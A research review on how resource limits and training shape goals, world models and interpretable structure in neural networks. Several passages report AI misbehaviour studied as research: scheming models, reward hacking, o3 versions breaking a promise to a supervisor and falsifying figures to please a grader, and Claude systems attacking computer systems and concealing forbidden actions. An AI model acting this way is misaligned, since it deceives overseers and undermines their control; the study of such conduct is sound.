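The researchers tried a simpler version of this procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's competence assumption. The procedure still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to cases with hidden information and randomness.

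None of this shows that the system contains a goal, because the theorem takes the goal as an input. It assumes that the agent will pursue whatever goal it is given, and doesn't describe what the agent would do without one. The researchers also note that their proof shows that a world model exists in the agent's policy (its full pattern of responses), not that the agent uses the model to plan.

In principle, a giant table of responses would satisfy the theorem. But the 20-state environment has 100 state-action pairs, so there are 10^20 chains of ten subgoals that each name one pair. No real system could store a row for each chain, so resource limits rule out the table, and the agent has to compute its responses. The limits don't determine whether it does this by searching or by combining a large number of heuristics.

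### Coherence without a goal

An older argument for goals uses coherence theorems. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a little for each swap, someone can trade it around the circle until it has no money left. The theorems show that an agent that avoids all losses of this kind behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. Training and competition should remove agents that waste resources, so those that remain should look like utility maximisers.

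Rohin Shah objected in a 2018 post, *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, that a utility function can assign a value to any history of events, including histories that differ only in what the agent did. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that gives 1 to histories in which it twitches and 0 to all others. If every behaviour maximises some utility function, we can't predict what a system will do just from knowing that it maximises utility.

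In a discussion of *Selection Theorems*, Shah clarified that coherence arguments can work with an added assumption, for example that there is some resource the agent doesn't value for its own sake. Money is that resource in the example above. The twitching robot has no use for money, but an agent that needs money for other things does badly if it pays to go in circles. Wentworth accepts that today's coherence theorems have serious problems, but thinks better theorems could show what evolution or training selects for.

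The assumption about resources makes the argument more informative about behaviour, but not about mechanism. According to *Selection Theorems*, coherence theorems show only that an agent behaves as if it were maximising a utility function. An optimal agent doesn't have to represent that function internally, as the mail sorter showed.

Resource limits also make it harder to infer a goal from behaviour. *Goal-directedness* gives the example of a wasp that drowns in a trap baited with sugar water. If we look for the goal that best predicts where the wasp ends up, we'll conclude that it wanted to be in the trap. Similarly, a chess program that usually loses to a stronger opponent will seem to be trying to lose. The post proposes explaining behaviour by a goal together with constraints, such as the number of positions a chess program can examine per move. This explains the wasp's behaviour, but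 it also gives the observer more to adjust, which was Rahnev's complaint about resource-rational models of people.

### Short programs are often slow

The compression argument also leaves out the time that search takes. A search procedure may have a short description, but it must examine options each time the system acts. A stored response takes more memory but almost no time. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues) compares two chess programs, one that looks up each position in a table of earlier games and one that plays out possible continuations. More memory mainly helps the first program, and more time per move mainly helps the second. A severe memory limit therefore favours search, and a severe time limit favours the table.

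How much this matters depends on how training penalises running time. Suppose a set of stored responses takes 10,000 bits and one step to run, while a search takes 2,000 bits and 1,000 steps. If each step counts as c bits, the search is better only when c is below about 8. Theorists sometimes penalise the logarithm of the running time instead, a measure that Leonid Levin introduced. The 1,000 steps then add only about 10 bits, and the search is much better.

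Neither rule fits a transformer very well. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a search short enough to fit in them takes no extra time, and a longer one is impossible in a single pass. Written reasoning is closer to the first rule if developers penalize each token. Training could therefore put strong pressure on a model to shorten its written reasoning but almost none to save time within its layers.

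Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* applies both considerations to the worry that a model might behave well in training only to gain power later. Many goals, including very simple ones, would give a model a reason to do this, so a preference for simplicity might favour such a model. But it would also have to spend time working out how to appear well behaved, which a model that simply wanted to do the task would not, so a preference for speed counts against it. Knowing only that training is "efficient" isn't enough to determine which effect is stronger.

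### Many small drives

Reinforcement learning might also produce something between a collection of heuristics and a single goal. In 2022 Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, and that this computation need not represent reward. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes Turner's example of a system that picks up trash. The system might contain a pattern that makes it grab any trash near the centre of its view. Each reward makes the pattern more influential, but the system may have no representation of a clean room.

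Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea into shard theory, mainly as an account of human values. A shard is a drive that becomes active in situations like those where reward strengthened it. For example, a person may care about their health at the doctor's and about cake at a party. Shards can guide planning while they are active, so the theory allows for learners having goals. It predicts that they have many goals, each with limited range, and that none governs all their behaviour.

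Separate drives can avoid wasting resources without merging into a single goal. The argument for merging is that if one drive undoes another's work, the system will do worse than a rival with a single goal, so training should remove the conflict. But a system with one drive for speed and one for accuracy can avoid this waste by accepting a change only if neither drive loses by it. It will then refuse to trade speed for accuracy or accuracy for speed, so no series of trades can leave it with less of either. Wentworth describes a more general result. When agents have internal state, as most trained agents do, the argument from coherence supports a set of utility functions, one for each "subagent", rather than a single one.

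A better reply is that limited drives may not be enough when training is varied. A strategy that earns reward in every task has an advantage over a habit like grabbing trash, which earns reward only where there is trash. Researchers have recently started to calculate the size of this advantage.

### What reinforcement learning selects

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows its approach from population genetics. Before reinforcement learning, developers usually train a language model to imitate good answers, and the resulting model shows different behaviours at different rates. The report describes how those rates change under GRPO, a common method that compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the ones that score above average more likely.

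Suppose a fraction π of the answers show some behaviour, and these answers score higher than the others by g. They beat the average by (1 − π)g, and the others fall short of it by πg. The strength of each effect also depends on how often the answers occur, so the log-odds L of the behaviour change at the rate

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

where κη is a constant for the training recipe. A rare behaviour grows slowly at first, because few answers contain it. By this formula, a behaviour that starts in 0.1% of answers takes about nine times as long to reach half of them as one that starts in 1%. The report compares predicted and actual changes across 318 training runs, and finds that starting rates and advantages together predict the results better than starting rates alone. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also finds that behaviours which are common at the start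 tend to pull further ahead.

This seems to favour local tricks, which are probably much more common at the start than elaborate reasoning about goals. Training in many different environments can reverse the result. Suppose 1% of answers in each environment use a trick that works only there, and one answer in 10,000 across all environments uses a general strategy with the same advantage. With a single environment, the formula implies that the trick spreads about 93 times faster. If developers divide the same amount of training among many environments, only a small share of it strengthens each trick, but all of it strengthens the general strategy. With more than about 93 environments, the general strategy takes over first.

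This example assumes that progress in one environment carries over fully to the others, and it ignores competition between the strategies. But *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result using a mathematical toy model of when training selects reasoning about reward over behaviours that earn reward without it. In that model, the rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more varied training has to be before it dominates, and the boundary is close to a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. The invented example has the same property, since making the general strategy ten times rarer raises the required number of environments about tenfold.

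Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Arguments about these pressures have so far been mostly qualitative, and the framework is meant to let researchers test them against measurements.

In the invented example, the general strategy wins only because the total amount of training is fixed. With unlimited training, a system could also learn every local trick, and the general strategy would lose its advantage. In theory, then, a resource limit can favour something like a goal, though the scarce resource here is training per environment, not memory. The example also suggests that a modern language model's goal might be "do what scores well", because its training tasks may have little in common except that something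 scores the result, and few other aims would help in all of them.

### Testing for reward-seeking

A model whose goal is a high score behaves the same way as one whose goal is to do the task whenever the scoring is good. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward-seeking, in which a model works out what would score well and acts on it, from reward-hacking, in which it earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. A well-known game-playing agent steered a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. This was reward-hacking but not reward-seeking, because the agent had no concept of reward. A model might also seek reward without hacking it, for example if it avoids cheating on a programming test only because it predicts that the grader would notice.

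*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tells the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers, and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. The researchers change the belief by training the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe what the grader rewards. They don't put this information in the prompt because a capable model might not believe it, or might recognise a test.

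Changing one belief isn't enough. In early experiments, a model that learned of one authority's preference often assumed that others shared it. If the grader likes a certain coding style, perhaps users do too, and a helpful model would adopt it for their sake. The researchers therefore gave each model two opposing beliefs, for example that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

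Δ = logit R(grader wants it, users don't) − logit R(users want it, grader doesn't)

where R is how often the model uses the style, and logit R is the logarithm of R/(1 − R). Δ is positive if the model sides with the grader.

The researchers checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in nearly all cases. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to that version and not to the method. They suggest several reasons, including that the original model already favoured the grader and that this version had learned its preference least well.

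They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. For each stage they trained 36 copies, covering three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and both directions of disagreement. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed in the other two, and the researchers don't know why. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

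In a further test, about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool it needed to finish its task. The documents stated either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The last column of the table shows the researchers' percentages converted into the measure above.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
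|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as after it read the first set, so the first set didn't make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. A second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a report, showed a similar pattern.

The test for goal-directed structure is to change a system's goal while leaving its knowledge alone. Højmark and colleagues came close to this by changing the model's knowledge instead, and its behaviour shifted as it would if the model had a fairly stable aim of satisfying the grader. A collection of coding habits wouldn't explain the shift, because nothing in the documents described how AI models behave. However, the experiment doesn't show where the aim is in the network, or whether approval is the model's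 final goal or a means to something else.

Some evidence comes from inside other models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to cheat in, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. Because they intervened on the representation itself, this is better evidence of an internal goal than a change in behaviour alone. But a model could also use information about the grader to choose between several learned habits.

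The effect did not appear when *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Perhaps Olmo's training was too short or too uniform, or perhaps the model is not capable enough to reason about its grader. The theory of varied training would allow any of these explanations, so testing it requires an experiment that changes only the variety of training.

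Reward-seeking may also be limited to certain situations. Højmark and colleagues treat it as a property of a model in a particular kind of task, and suggest that a model might reason about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation. If so, even a strategy this general would resemble one of Turner's context-bound drives, though it would be active in more situations than most.

### Consistent errors and random ones

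If a system has a stable goal that its developers didn't intend, its failures should point in a consistent direction. Alexander Hägele and colleagues tested for this in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They gave models the same task many times and divided the error into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which differs between attempts:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

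Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 3 has an incoherence of 0, because all its error is bias. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half has an incoherence of 1. If a model answers 1 half the time and 5 the other half, its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 4, so its incoherence is 4/(9 + 4), or about 0.31.

Across the models and tasks in the study, failures became more incoherent as the models reasoned or acted for longer. The effect of model size varied by experiment, but in several cases larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The researchers conclude that future failures on long, difficult tasks may look more like accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

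This counts against the idea that capability automatically brings a single consistent aim. But incoherent errors don't rule out a goal, because a system that searches for a way to reach a fixed goal and often runs out of time will fail differently on each attempt. Consistent errors don't prove a goal exists either, since a single bad heuristic can produce the same wrong answer every time.

The study also asked a different question from the one Højmark and colleagues asked. Averaging over attempts in which a model has the same beliefs can't show how its behaviour would change if its beliefs changed. The late version of o3 could make unpredictable mistakes in its code and still reliably break its promise whenever it thinks the grader rewards that. Running both tests on the same model would be useful for predicting harm, because it could show whether reward-seeking becomes less consistent as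 tasks get longer.

### Limiting systems on purpose

If limits influence what forms inside a system, developers could choose those limits with safety in mind. Hyland and colleagues propose building AI from many specialised agents, each with deliberate limits on what it can observe, compute and do. One agent might plan, another write code and a third check the results. For example, no agent with access to both private data and untrusted web pages would be able to send messages outside the company, because an attacker could use that combination to steal the data. The agents' messages to each other would pass through channels that people can monitor.

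They argue that narrow agents are easier to understand and test, and less likely to have hidden goals because their abilities are limited. If something went wrong, developers could trace the failure to one component and repair it without changing the rest. People also have long experience of governing groups of limited agents through contracts, markets and institutions, but very little of governing one very capable mind.

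Hyland and colleagues discuss several objections themselves:

- A group of simple agents can behave in ways that are harder to predict than the behaviour of one model. They reply that people can read messages between agents more easily than a network's activations.
- Some work, such as open-ended scientific research, is hard to divide. They would allow more general agents where a task needs them.
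- Planning and persuasion are useful as well as dangerous, so developers can't simply remove them. They would separate planning from the authority to act.
- The agent that coordinates the others may need so much information and power that it becomes the kind of system they wanted to avoid. They suggest limiting the coordinator too, or dividing its job.

Coordination also uses resources, and Hyland and colleagues accept that their systems would have less general ability for the same amount of computation. This is a serious practical problem because a company that limits its agents will compete with others that don't, and the proposal offers no way to prevent this without regulation.

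Another difficulty is that nobody knows which limits to choose. Hyland and colleagues point out that bounded optimality and resource rationality explain why a limited agent gives up some performance to save resources, but not which limits would produce a particular set of abilities. These theories also don't explain which limits would produce an explicit goal. Hyland and colleagues suggest that agents that must save resources will tend to have simpler policies that are easier to interpret. But a simple policy can be a short search program with an explicit goal, and a severe limit on memory is one of the conditions that favour such a program.

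Limits on access are safer in this respect, because an agent that can't send messages can't leak data whatever its internal structure. To influence the structure itself, developers could restrict the range of tasks an agent trains on, as the theory of varied training suggests. An agent trained on only a few kinds of task has less reason to develop a strategy that works everywhere, such as reward-seeking. It could still learn to cheat in those tasks, as the boat did, but the trick would probably be of little use elsewhere.

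## Do systems under the same limits end up alike, and does that help us read them?

Choosing an agent's limits to make it safer works only if the same limits have similar effects each time someone trains an agent. If they do, researchers could also study one network in detail and use what they learn to interpret others. The evidence is mixed even for very small networks, and the answer depends on how similar we require the networks to be.

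### Two ways to add on a clock

The best-studied case is modular addition, the clock arithmetic from the grokking experiments. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does it. The network places each number at a point on a circle and adds the angles of the two points. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The total is 390°, the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

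Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks and found that some used a method they call the Pizza instead of Nanda's, which they call the Clock. A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3 and 10 + 6 both make 4. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint of 10 and 6 lies towards 8, directly opposite. Every pair that makes 4 has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8, so the network can work out the answer from that line.

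The Pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The pairs 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers, but both midpoints are at the centre. The weakness is visible in the score that each method gives to a possible answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between consecutive numbers. Both methods give the right answer the highest score, but the extra factor in the Pizza method shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that two numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. When researchers left a Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

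The network's design strongly influenced which method it learned. The Clock has to multiply one input by another, which attention can do. The Pizza only needs absolute values, which ordinary units compute easily. Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the attention mechanism a network could use, and found that networks switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as it increased. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched, possibly because extra width helps the ordinary units more than it helps attention. This is a good example of an available resource predicting a network's algorithm as well as its performance.

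However, the prediction covers only some of the networks. Among the transformers that reached perfect accuracy, 34% of those with one layer arranged their numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest used lines or more complicated curves that the researchers did not explain.

### Competition between circles

For arithmetic modulo 59, there are 29 possible circles, each with the numbers in a different order. A network's random starting weights contain faint traces of all of them, but only three to five usually survive training. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares this to species competing for limited resources.

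The resource here is the embedding dimension, the number of values the network uses to represent each input. More circles survived as the researchers raised it from 16 to 128. A circle's initial strength in the starting weights correlated with its survival rate at 0.85. When the researchers strengthened one circle well above the others before training, it nearly always survived. A simple classifier identified the survivors with 84% accuracy from each circle's initial strength and early growth.

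The circles also depend on one another. A network reduced to one circle couldn't do the task, while three circles brought the error close to zero. So the task and the embedding dimension together roughly predict the number of circles, but which ones survive depends largely on the random starting weights. Extra capacity makes the network more redundant, which may make it more robust but also gives researchers more to analyze.

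Some of the networks in which Zhong and colleagues found no circles may have had them. They looked in the few directions along which the embeddings vary most, and Ding and colleagues found that these directions match the true circles only loosely when a network has several.

### One algorithm or several?

The Clock and the Pizza could also be two versions of a single algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both resemble the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

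Each circle in the networks narrows down the answer like one of these remainders. A neuron responds when the answer falls within a certain stretch of its circle. The numbers in that stretch may be far apart in ordinary counting, because each circle orders them differently. Together, several circles leave only one possible answer.

This account predicts how many circles a network needs. Suppose it uses m circles chosen at random for arithmetic modulo n. The right answer will beat every rival by at least a fraction δ of its own score, with a probability of at least ρ, if

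m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With n = 59, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, five circles are enough, and making n a hundred times larger raises the number only to nine. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of circles grew roughly with the logarithm of n in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention. When they replaced the neurons' activity with the simple waves the theory predicts, the networks still gave the right answers under a wide range of settings. Later layers of the transformers needed a slightly more complicated wave.

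McCracken and colleagues report one large exception that they can't explain. A network with a single hidden layer and fixed inputs uses every possible circle, of which there are 29 for modulo 59. Adding another layer, or letting the network learn how to represent its inputs, reduces the number to a handful. A theory that predicted structure from resources should be able to explain why such a small design change has this effect.

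*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) offers the related hypothesis that the variants all approximate the same geometric map from pairs of numbers to sums and differ only in their intermediate steps. If either account is right, researchers who study a new network of this kind should start by looking for circles. To predict which sums the network was most likely to get wrong, they would still need to know whether it used the Clock or the Pizza.

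### Do large models represent the world alike?

Nobody has a list of the possible algorithms for large models, so researchers usually compare the models' representations instead. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even when they have different designs and learn from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

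Their most striking evidence came from comparing vision models with language models. They gave a vision model a set of pictures and a language model the captions. For each picture, they found the other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly, then checked how many of their captions were also closest in the language model. If the vision model puts a dog closest to a wolf and a cat, and the language model puts it closest to a wolf and a fox, the overlap is one half. More capable language models overlapped more with vision models.

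*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) summarises the Platonic representation hypothesis as saying that models converge as they get larger and their tasks become more varied. If so, models become more alike as their limits are relaxed. The hypothesis attributes this to the world they all have to represent, not to shared limits.

How much convergence researchers find depends on how they measure it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues themselves saw only a very weak trend towards convergence when they used CKA, a measure that compares the overall pattern of similarities instead of the nearest neighbours. Larger models can also get higher scores by chance. For example, a researcher who reports the best match between a layer in one model and a layer in another has 144 pairs to choose from if each model has 12 layers,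 but 2,304 if each has 48.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for this in 2026 by comparing each score with those for randomly paired inputs. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend with model size largely disappeared for measures of overall similarity but remained for nearest neighbours. Larger models were more alike in which items they placed close together, but not in how close they placed them, which supports a weaker version of the hypothesis.

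Newer tests also support a limited form of convergence. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues in newer language models if the captions are clean and informative. But vision models still resemble each other much more than they resemble language models. Captions may cause part of this gap, because a single caption leaves out most of a picture. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* shows that two models could represent a scene identically and still get an imperfect alignment score. If the true alignment were 0.8 and the captions were 60% reliable, the measured alignment would be 0.48.

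*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) treats each measure as a separate test of what two models share. It finds that the training method and objective determine which tests independently trained models reliably pass. So similar resources aren't enough to predict which parts of two models' representations will match.

Even a perfect match would not show how the models use their representations. Clock and Pizza networks both place numbers on circles, so a comparison of their embeddings could find them identical even though the networks process the circles differently. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a similar concern that high scores could reflect chance correlations, and suggests studying what representations do in a task.

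One such test is model stitching. Researchers connect the early layers of one model to the later layers of another and see whether the combination still works. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes this as a rigorous test of whether two models' representations are interchangeable. A successful stitch is better evidence than a similarity score, but it wouldn't show that the later layers of both models use the same algorithm.

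### Three features in two dimensions

Limits can also make a network's representations harder to read. A layer with too few dimensions to give each feature its own can either drop some features or keep them in superposition, where features share dimensions. Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied both outcomes in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

Suppose a layer has only two neurons but needs to store three features, A, B and C. Each feature is either off (0) or on (1). The layer can give them directions 120° apart:

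| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in that feature's row, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only A is on, the totals are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so it reads all three correctly. If A and B are both on, it reads each as 0.5. If all three are on, they cancel out and it reads each as 0.

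Sharing is therefore worthwhile only if the features are seldom on together. If each feature is on with probability s, independently of the others, sharing has an average squared error of 1.5s² + 1.5s³. Giving two features a neuron each and always guessing the average value of the third has an error of s(1 − s).

| How often each feature is on | Error with sharing | Error with one feature dropped |
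|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.004 | 0.048 |
| 20% | 0.072 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.25 |

Sharing is the better of these two arrangements whenever each feature is on less than a third of the time. Most specific features are rare in text, and few sentences mention both chess and volcanoes. So limited width predicts superposition only when features are also rare in the data.

The same arrangement makes single neurons hard to interpret. In the example, neuron 2 is at 0 if all three features are off, if only A is on, or if B and C are both on. A researcher has to look at both neurons to tell these cases apart. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) explains that a neuron in a real network may respond to many unrelated concepts. The usual remedy is sparse dictionary learning, which trains a second network to translate the activations into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at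 once.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) points out that sparse dictionary methods hide complicated computations that researchers only partly understand. The resulting circuits may reflect the researchers' choice of features as well as the model's mechanism.

### Making connections scarce instead

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this tangling during training. An ordinary network has a fixed width and lets every unit connect to every unit in the next layer, so sharing dimensions is efficient. They instead made the network wide and allowed very few connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

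The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it, replacing all activations outside the circuit with their averages. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit sharply reduced performance, so the model was relying on it.

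One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. It has nine connections and a total of 12 units and channels. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One is active for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where that second signal determines the closing mark.

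Another circuit determines how many brackets the model puts at the end of a list, such as two for a list within a list. The model measures depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens. The average is 0.2 if 2 out of 10 tokens are open brackets, but only 0.02 if 2 out of 100 are. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would put too few brackets at the end of a long nested list, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

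This is strong evidence for the explanation, which predicted an error that the researchers had not used to find the circuit. It is also some evidence of convergence, since models with very different limits failed in the same way. But they could have failed for different reasons, and Gao and colleagues describe only preliminary work connecting the sparse models' circuits to those of ordinary models.

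Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. At a fixed model size, allowing fewer connections (nonzero weights) made models easier to interpret but less capable. Making models larger with the same number of connections improved both interpretability and capability, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of connections. They think sparse models are unlikely to ever match the most capable ordinary ones.

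Sparse models are also only partly clear. A researcher needed about a day to understand each of three circuits, even though the team had chosen them because they looked simple. In more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful even when width is plentiful. More encouragingly, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights have an understandable role by themselves, far more than in ordinary models.

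### Splitting up the weights

It takes less compute to leave a trained network as it is and look for parts in its weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) splits the weights into components that add up to the original network. Its method searches for a split in which only a few components matter for any one input, using the minimum description length principle that Moskovitz and colleagues applied to their two networks.

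Suppose there are C components, and it takes α bits to record how much one of them matters for an input. Recording this for all of them takes Cα bits. If only k of them matter, it is enough to name those and record how much each matters, which takes

k · (log₂ C + α) bits

With 1,024 components and α = 10, the full record takes 10,240 bits. If only 20 components matter, the shorter record takes 400 bits. The method searches for components that keep this shorter record small for each input.

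The result depends on α, which the researcher chooses. At α = 0, all the components merge and the method returns the original network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a similar measure to group small pieces of a language model's weights into larger components. The choice of measure rests on the assumption that mechanisms with longer descriptions are harder for people to understand. The components were cleaner in a model trained only on simple stories, a much narrower range of text than most language models learn from.

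Training doesn't minimise this description length. Simplicity bias might lead a network to form parts that are easy to describe, but a short description could also be a convenient summary of a network that has no such parts. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to change one component and check that the change affects only what the description predicts.

### Many explanations for one network

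Many explanations of a network can pass even careful tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR for two inputs. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on, or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and combine the results.

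The researchers tried every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, they found 536 ways to label a circuit's units as logical steps consistent with the units' activations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched their steps. Both algorithms passed the usual test, in which changing a step in the network has the same effect as changing it in the algorithm. The researchers found 159 perfect matches in all.

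This differs from a tie between optimal programs because all these explanations describe a single network whose weights the researchers know exactly. The problem also got worse as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, with the median number of labelled circuits rising from 38 to 910,000.

Training a network to compute several logical functions at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of functions rose to four, then showed no clear change. The researchers had expected the drop, because a network with more to do has less spare capacity. So limited capacity, which makes single neurons harder to read, may also rule out some false explanations of the whole network.

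Similar disagreements occur in practice. McCracken and colleagues describe two teams that studied networks trained to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. One team concluded that the networks used a general method based on linear operations. The other trained networks under the same conditions and concluded that they used cosets, the exact version of the number groups in McCracken's theory.

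One reply is that many of the 85 circuits could do the task but are not what the network relies on. Researchers can rule out some of these by disabling circuits, as Gao and colleagues did, and then prefer the simplest remaining explanation. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that many incompatible circuits remain even when researchers require them to be both accurate and as small as possible. It also gives an example of two equally simple explanations that are mirror images of each other, so researchers could not use simplicity to choose between them.

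Large models trained on varied data might have fewer explanations than these toy networks. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility but say it needs to be demonstrated. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the system. Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously and point to classical mechanics, where two formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that success on a test supports a broader claim only if no explanation could pass the test yet fail in the cases that matter.

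The bracket circuit shows how to meet this condition. An explanation based on averaging and one based on exact counting make the same predictions for short lists but different ones for long lists, so testing long lists helped tell them apart. The condition is much harder to meet for hidden goals such as reward-seeking, because developers may not think of a situation in which the predictions differ.

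Researchers can at least state the assumptions their conclusions depend on. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists them for common methods. For example, swapping activations between inputs identifies the right circuit only if the swap doesn't activate another, normally inactive circuit. Better ways to compare explanations would also help. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), the standard formal test of whether an explanation matches a network is pass-or-fail, so it is hard to use with partly correct explanations.

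### What a prediction would be good for

Structural predictions could help researchers choose between explanations by making some more likely before anyone examines the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that there are often no general laws about which circuits to expect in a network. In the few cases where researchers have something like a law, it saves work. For example, someone studying a new network that does modular addition can look for a handful of circles straight away. If the network makes little use of attention, they can check whether it is less certain when adding numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

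The predictions for language models are less specific. Limited width suggests looking for directions across many neurons instead of studying neurons one at a time. Limited depth suggests using unusually long inputs to test for shortcuts. These predictions don't specify which features or shortcuts a model has, but they do rule out some poor methods of finding them.

Some leading research teams have stopped making complete explanations their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of a model's mechanisms by breaking the model into parts and describing how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve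 safety within about 18 months, and on describing what models think at different levels of detail.

Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but partial answers are now more urgently needed. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. Some AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. To investigate such an incident, developers need to know what the model was considering when it acted, but they don't need to understand every circuit.

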